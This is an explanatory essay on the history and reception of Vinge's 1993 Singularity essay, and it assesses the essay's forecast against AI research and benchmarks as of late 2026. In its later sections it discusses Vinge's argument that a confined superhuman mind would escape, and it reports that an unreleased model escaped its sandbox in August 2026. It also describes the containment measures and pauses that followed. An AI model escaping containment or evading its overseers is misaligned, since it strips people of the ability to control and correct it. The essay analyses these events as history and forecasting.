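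His listeners challenged the assumption that the machines would keep competing as animals do. They asked why a survival instinct would last in beings that are practically immortal, and wondered whether many merged minds would get bogged down like a bureaucracy. They also suggested that the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and leave everyone else alone.

### The panel

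On the closing panel, Moravec defended the assumption about competition. Geoffrey Landis, the moderator, asked what purpose machines would have once they were smarter than people and factories could produce them. Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out that Moravec hadn't said "competing against us", and Moravec replied that people would no longer be competing. He imagined companies automating every job, from the president to the sales force, and paying taxes that supported people. "We are just retired," he said. At first the companies would compete for people's money, because they would still need to buy land and raw materials, but later they would compete for territory in space.

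Krueger asked why computers would compete, since they have no drive to reproduce. He suspected that they would cooperate and stagnate unless people programmed competition into them. Moravec replied that selection works on companies even if their machines have no drive to compete. Some companies will expand faster than others, if only by chance, he said, and where there is open territory, the fastest will end up dominant. Vinge said that the builders of the first successful robots would probably have a motive for making them competitive. He added that the competition might look strange to an animal, since bacteria, for instance, share successful genes with one another.

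Moravec's version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't require the machine to have a motive. But it undermines the comfortable retirement he had just described. A company that pays taxes to support people has less to spend on growth than one that doesn't, so selection favors companies that find a way to avoid the taxes. Moravec also expected people to become a tiny part of the companies' business, and by then it is hard to see who could make the companies pay.

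Landis then asked how anyone could design something more intelligent than themselves. Vinge said that the word "design" had to be weakened, because nobody could do it if designing meant understanding the result as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. He said programmers of the largest systems were already letting their tools produce partial solutions, keeping the ones that looked good, and doing more of whatever worked. He added that parents don't understand the children they produce either.

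Moravec supported this with an example from robotics. In the 1970s, programmers wrote vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 they had about a hundred times as much computing power, and the programs that worked best had several thousand settings, which another program adjusted until performance stopped improving. This is a good answer to Landis, since the method replaces understanding with search and a way of scoring the results. Nobody on the panel mentioned that it also makes Vinge's problem of confinement harder, because people who don't understand what they have built will have trouble checking whether it follows their rules.

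An audience member objected that the panelists were really talking about speed. They said an adding machine was already faster than a person at one task, and that people might no more recognize a higher intelligence than a rose bush understands the deer eating it. Landis similarly said that Einstein's theory of relativity would have been just as impressive if it had taken him fifty years. Moravec argued that a mind with more speed and memory can finish larger problems in the time available, and so is smarter in every practical sense. They were debating the distinction between weak and strong superhumanity from Vinge's essay, but the transcript has no comment from him at this point.

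Stoker turned the discussion from what would happen to what people wanted. If people were going to build machines that put them out of business within fifty years, she asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger said that people would always invent new tasks. He said they had already accepted that oxen were stronger and calculators were better at arithmetic, and it hadn't hurt them much. He also said that people were competing to reach the place nobody wanted to go, which is close to Vinge's argument against bans. Moravec thought people might live in small groups, as hunter-gatherers once did, but living off robots instead of the land.

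Neither of them answered Stoker's question. When oxen and calculators took over some tasks, people moved to work that animals and machines couldn't do, but she was asking about machines that are better than people at everything. When she pressed the point, Moravec said only that the machines would become part of the landscape. Landis ended by asking each panelist which technology they would like right away, and Vinge asked for a cheap way to get cargo into orbit.

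### Brand's invitation

Brand edited the Summer 1993 issue of Whole Earth Review (1993) while Rheingold was finishing a book on virtual communities, and Brand wanted a piece by Vinge for the issue. In his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), Brand wrote that the idea had "haunted" him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. He was convinced that accelerating technology was already distorting institutions and expectations, whether or not a Singularity was coming. When he asked Vinge for his current views, Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject in Ohio, so the exchange must have been soon after the end of March. Vinge revised the paper, but not in time for the Summer issue. The Fall issue of Whole Earth Review (1993) came out on September 12, and the essay ran in the Winter issue, dated December 10.

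The proceedings appeared in the same month. NASA's catalog record, *Vision 21* (1993), dates them December 1, but catalogers often enter the first of the month when they know only the month, so either version may have been printed first.

### What changed in the magazine

Vinge fairly described the magazine version as "slightly different". It presents the same argument in the same order, often word for word, and keeps the forecast of 2005 to 2030. The most noticeable omission is the abstract, so people who quote its prediction that "the human era will be ended", as many do, are quoting the symposium version. The shorter title also leaves out the promise to explain how to survive.

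Some of the smaller cuts make the forecast sound firmer. In the symposium version, the first three routes to superhuman intelligence depend "in large part" on better hardware, and Vinge bases his date "largely" on the hardware trend. The magazine version omits both qualifications. It also omits the words "I argue in this paper" before the claim that humanity is on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Vinge was probably just saving space.

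The magazine version cuts more from the section on confinement. It keeps the claim that the fast-thinking prisoner would escape, but drops the idea that it would do so by giving its masters "helpful advice", which was the more persuasive part of the argument.

Vinge also dropped Asimov's name and his own description of what built-in rules might achieve if they worked. It imagined a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. He called this a wonderful dream, though he admitted that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being. Without this passage, readers still learn why he expected rules to fail, but not what he thought people would lose. The discussion of how bad the new era could be is also bleaker without Good's rule about how to treat inferiors.

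Other cuts are odd for a magazine whose readers met on the WELL and whose editors treated computers as a political subject. Vinge removed his remark that the Internet might get to the Singularity first, and his claim that computer systems would collapse under their own complexity if administrators couldn't turn to the "group mind" of Usenet for help. The magazine version also omits a warning that came with his suggestions for office networks, that in politics the same tools would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.

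Brand wrote in his introduction that he could think of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. That description fits the symposium version better than the magazine version. About nine of the symposium version's thirty listed sources are works of fiction, and several of the passages that cite them are missing from the magazine. One of the missing passages mentions a Greg Bear story in which the great changes take a few hours, and another mentions the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

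### Free copies and a printed reply

Vinge made both versions easy to share. The notice on his university page lets anyone copy or translate the symposium version in any medium, as long as they copy it word for word and keep the notice. Vinge also told readers there that the paper was available from NASA's technical reports server. The magazine version allows noncommercial copying of the complete text, and Moravec's website at Carnegie Mellon has a copy with that permission at the top. Both web pages refer to the Winter 1993 issue as already published, so their present versions date from after the magazine and don't show whether the essay was circulating online earlier.

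William Calvin's reply, "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition", directly followed the essay in Whole Earth Review. Its title suggests advice on how to approach the change rather than a denial that it could happen. Calvin was a sensible choice, since Vinge's dates depended on how much computing a brain does. Calvin worked at the University of Washington School of Medicine and had studied physics before turning to the brain, according to the biographical note to his *The Emergence of Intelligence*.

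That article, which Calvin published in *Scientific American* in October 1994 and later expanded into the book *How Brains Think* (1996), traces language, foresight and musical skill to a shared facility that also improves rapid movements. Hardware parity does not account for how a brain organizes its processing.

Vinge's copying notice covered his essay but not Calvin's reply, so people who found the essay online could easily read it without knowing that the magazine had printed a reply.

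## How was the essay received later, and how have its claims fared?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the essay examined critically. He thought that thousands of conversations about the Singularity had already taken place but had ranged too widely to test the idea. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. Kelly, Calvin, Good, Moravec and Drexler were also invited but did not comment. From September 6 to 20, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

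### What Vinge conceded in 1998

Vinge began his replies by reducing his thesis to two points. Superhuman intelligence was "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for a few more years, and once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This is much more modest than the essay, in which he had written that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Neither point includes a runaway, a date or the end of the human era, though he still believed the change would be very fast.

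The commenters objected most often to Vinge's claim that people could know nothing about a world run by superhuman minds. He had compared people facing such minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly, while people can and also have several sciences of mind to help them. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to shut down discussion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

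Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. This was a retreat, because the Singularity took its name from the strong claim. He now pictured a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose intuition was extraordinarily good. He also said that if the change came slowly, working out what such minds might be like would be a matter of life and death.

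Hanson also doubted the runaway. He wrote that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades, yet chips had not begun to improve any faster, because designing them had become harder too. Max More, a leading Extropian, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. Vinge's case for a fast change was mostly an analogy with past progress, which doesn't resolve Hanson's objection. Vinge told More that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one, but three years later his guess was still that it would be fast. When a New York Times reporter asked how long machines would take to get from human level to something much better, he answered "Maybe 36 hours", according to a repost titled *NYTimes on Vinge*.

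The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that superhuman minds would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge disagreed, because he expected them to build their own infrastructure soon. He was more receptive to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested that superintelligent machines might not compete with people, much as people and bacteria flourish side by side. Vinge replied that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, though some "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck where people live.

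Vinge attached an essay from 1996 that developed the comparison with bacteria, which trade genes so freely that the losers' solutions survive. Something similar happens when a company fails and its employees take what they know elsewhere. He thought that minds with weak boundaries between them might compete in this gentler way. In 1993 he had used people's treatment of animals to suggest how bad the new era could be, but he now called the bacterial model more appropriate. That model is only partly reassuring, because the losers themselves may not survive even though their knowledge does.

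More also pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't managed to build anything smarter. In reply, Vinge described a future in which even human-level AI never arrives. He invented a law for it, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so a thousandfold increase would add only three times that amount.

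Vinge didn't claim the law was true, but he explained how to tell whether events were heading that way. If programmers went on engineering large systems deterministically, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. This is one of his best forecasts. Neural networks, which programmers train on examples instead of writing out their rules, began to overtake older image-recognition methods in 2012 and are the basis of today's leading AI models.

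### From Vinge to AI risk research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, was one of the thirteen commenters. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He assumed that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is right, and he called it a hideously bad idea to give an AI arbitrary goals. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this, and for that reason distrusted his reaction. He observed that many successful ideologies had presented something as both good and inevitable, whether or not that was true.

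In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took its name from Vinge's term. He later abandoned the belief that a superintelligence would be good by default, and he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vinge's well-documented influence on him came largely through fiction. In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he "learned how I would be spending the rest of my life" when he read *True Names*, one of Vinge's earlier stories. He cited the essay's window of 2005 to 2030 only to say it matched his own guess.

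The evidence about Bostrom, who published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, is weaker. His 1998 comment already contains one of the book's central ideas, that the future depends on the values people give the first superintelligence. He imagined one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. But he was arguing against Vinge's claim of unpredictability, so the comment shows that he took the concept seriously but not that he got his own ideas from it.

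### A canceled issue and a talk about failure

In December 2002 the novelist Charlie Stross (2002) told the Extropians that Whole Earth was devoting an entire issue to the Singularity, probably in spring 2003, and had invited Vinge, Bruce Sterling, Cory Doctorow and Jaron Lanier to write for it. The issue never came out. In a note to his own contribution, *The Panopticon Singularity* (2004), Stross explained that the article was meant for number 111 and that the magazine had effectively stopped at number 110. Some of the other articles went online, according to ruk.ca's *What happened to Whole Earth?*. Stross's article used Vinge's word for a different danger, a state in which cheap cameras and computers automatically enforce every law, including the many that legislators never expected anyone to enforce in full.

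In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk at the Long Now Foundation, which Brand and Kelly had helped to found, on the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he thought a good scenario planner should consider the alternatives. He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the necessary software, and larger and larger projects collapse. Customers stop buying faster computers because nobody can make use of them, so manufacturers slow down, and hardware progress ends before reaching any physical limit. He now expected a stall to start with software and spread to hardware, whereas in 1993 he had expected it to start with hardware.

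He then described three long-term futures without a Singularity: a return to the nuclear standoff, a golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilization repeatedly falls and recovers. Long Now's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* reports that he thought the last was the most likely. His remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would require launch costs to fall at least tenfold. He had asked the 1993 panel for much the same thing.

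Late 2026 looks nothing like Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. In September, OpenAI had more demand than its computing power could meet, so it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

### Kelly's case against superhuman AI

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, published in Wired, Kelly (2017) compared people who expect a superhuman AI to the Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, waited for aircraft to return with more goods. He listed five assumptions behind the expectation, said that no evidence supported any of them, and proposed five "heresies" in their place.

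Kelly's main argument was that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Squirrels, for example, remember where they put thousands of acorns, and calculators excel at arithmetic. Kelly was right about the dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine that outdid people on every dimension they care about would be smarter than they are in any useful sense. Kelly answered that "no one entity will do all we do better", because engineering always involves tradeoffs and a general-purpose mind must perform worse than specialized ones. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from the same year, argued that his case was unconvincing and that machines would almost certainly surpass people eventually.

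Events have weakened the claim about tradeoffs. Kelly's picture of many narrow minds does not explain a general-purpose model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solves advanced mathematics problems and also works as a software engineer. At its launch, Latent Space reported scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. But abilities remain uneven, as Kelly expected. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the next version of Fable "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with gaps.

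Another of Kelly's claims is out of date. In 2017 he could find no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and he wrote that it wasn't getting twice as smart even every ten years. Researchers now have several measures of AI ability that double much faster than that, though Kelly could fairly object that each covers only part of intelligence. He had asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil about the question, and Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing and complexity, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. That answer is very close to Vinge's Counterpoint, but Kurzweil was hopeful because computing was also growing exponentially and he thought human-level AI was only a few steps away.

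Two of Kelly's remaining heresies are compatible with a Singularity. One is that humanlike thought may need living tissue, but a machine doesn't have to think like a person to surpass one. The other is that intelligence must have a limit, but Vinge had already told Hanson's commenters that nothing in his version becomes infinite. The limit matters only if it is close to human level. Kelly suggested that it might be, but gave no evidence.

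Kelly's last point, against what he called "thinkism", has held up best. Thinkism is the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Kelly argued that cells grow at their own speed, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He applied this to AI too, since inventing a better mind takes data and experiments as well as thought. He ended by conceding that he could be wrong and that the chance of a Singularity was "greater than zero", and he supported work on making AI friendly.

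### The forecast in late 2026

Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He died in March 2024. The prediction is hard to score because people could have the means to create such an intelligence before they actually create one. If a superhuman mind turns out to need only more of the methods that researchers were using in 2023, his admirers will be able to say he was right. The next claim in his abstract, that the human era would end shortly afterwards, has not come true. His window for the Singularity itself runs until 2030.

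The best evidence for the runaway comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models run experiments on eight open-ended research problems of the kind that leading AI companies work on. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

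This result helps settle how far a better thinker can do without experiments, which is what Vinge and Kelly disagree about. On these problems, the model needed only about 43 percent of the computing that the best expert used, a large saving. Most of Kelly's objection still holds, because the model still had to run experiments. The trend is more favorable to Vinge. The models' efficiency had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months. At that pace, it would rise within a year from 2.3 times the best expert's to about 37 times.

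There are good reasons not to extend the line that far. Eight problems is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.3 figure runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no acceleration in the quality of the models' final results, which still doubled every 14.6 months. And they gave the models the problems, whereas a runaway would also require machines to choose good ones. Anthropic tested that kind of judgment on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's preferred proposal about 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 50 percent for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what scientists went on to publish. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

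AI models also fall short in ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, and graded them as Epoch would grade its own staff. None met the standard for an employee on any task, so none fits Good's definition of a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. The best, Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had reported 65 percent for the leading models of that time in *We tried to automate Epoch*, so models may meet the standard before long.

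Hong and colleagues also observed that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks on which it beats people, which recalls More's Surge. So far machines have passed people in one activity after another over a period of years, which is closer to the slow transition Vinge hoped for than to his 36 hours.

Vinge's argument about confinement now looks stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Vinge had imagined a confined mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, but this model escaped with a much smaller advantage. Still, the company noticed the escape and responded. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it trains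 its most advanced models without live internet access and has a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. The escape shows that current confinement is not reliable, but it doesn't establish Vinge's claim that confinement can never work.

He also predicted that competition would defeat any attempt to stop. OpenAI has since shown that a leading company can hold back even at some disadvantage to itself. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, and it says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But the company does not expect to manage restraint alone. Siddiqui reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint pause with rivals, and that agreement might be difficult. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by ai-today.org,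 OpenAI now argues that a company holding back on its own can lose ground, and wants common thresholds for everyone. Vinge reasoned the same way about bans but concluded that negotiation was hopeless, whereas OpenAI sees a reason to negotiate, and a few short pauses are not enough evidence to show which view is right.

Vinge was wrong to expect that intelligence amplification (IA) would be easier than AI and outpace it. He reasoned that engineers could build on human minds without first finding out what a mind is, but training let them build AI without knowing that either, much as he had suggested on the 1993 panel. Links to the brain, the kind of IA he described in most technical detail, are still largely experimental medicine. People now commonly work with capable computers, a looser kind of IA, but this has spread because AI improved. Vinge remained interested in the subject and gave a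 talk on group minds at Singularity University in 2012.

In 1998 he had named persistent technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, as another sign that the Singularity was approaching. Epoch's results suggest that models can't yet simply take over white-collar jobs like those of its own staff. But employers may hire fewer people long before models can do that, if AI helps each person get more done.
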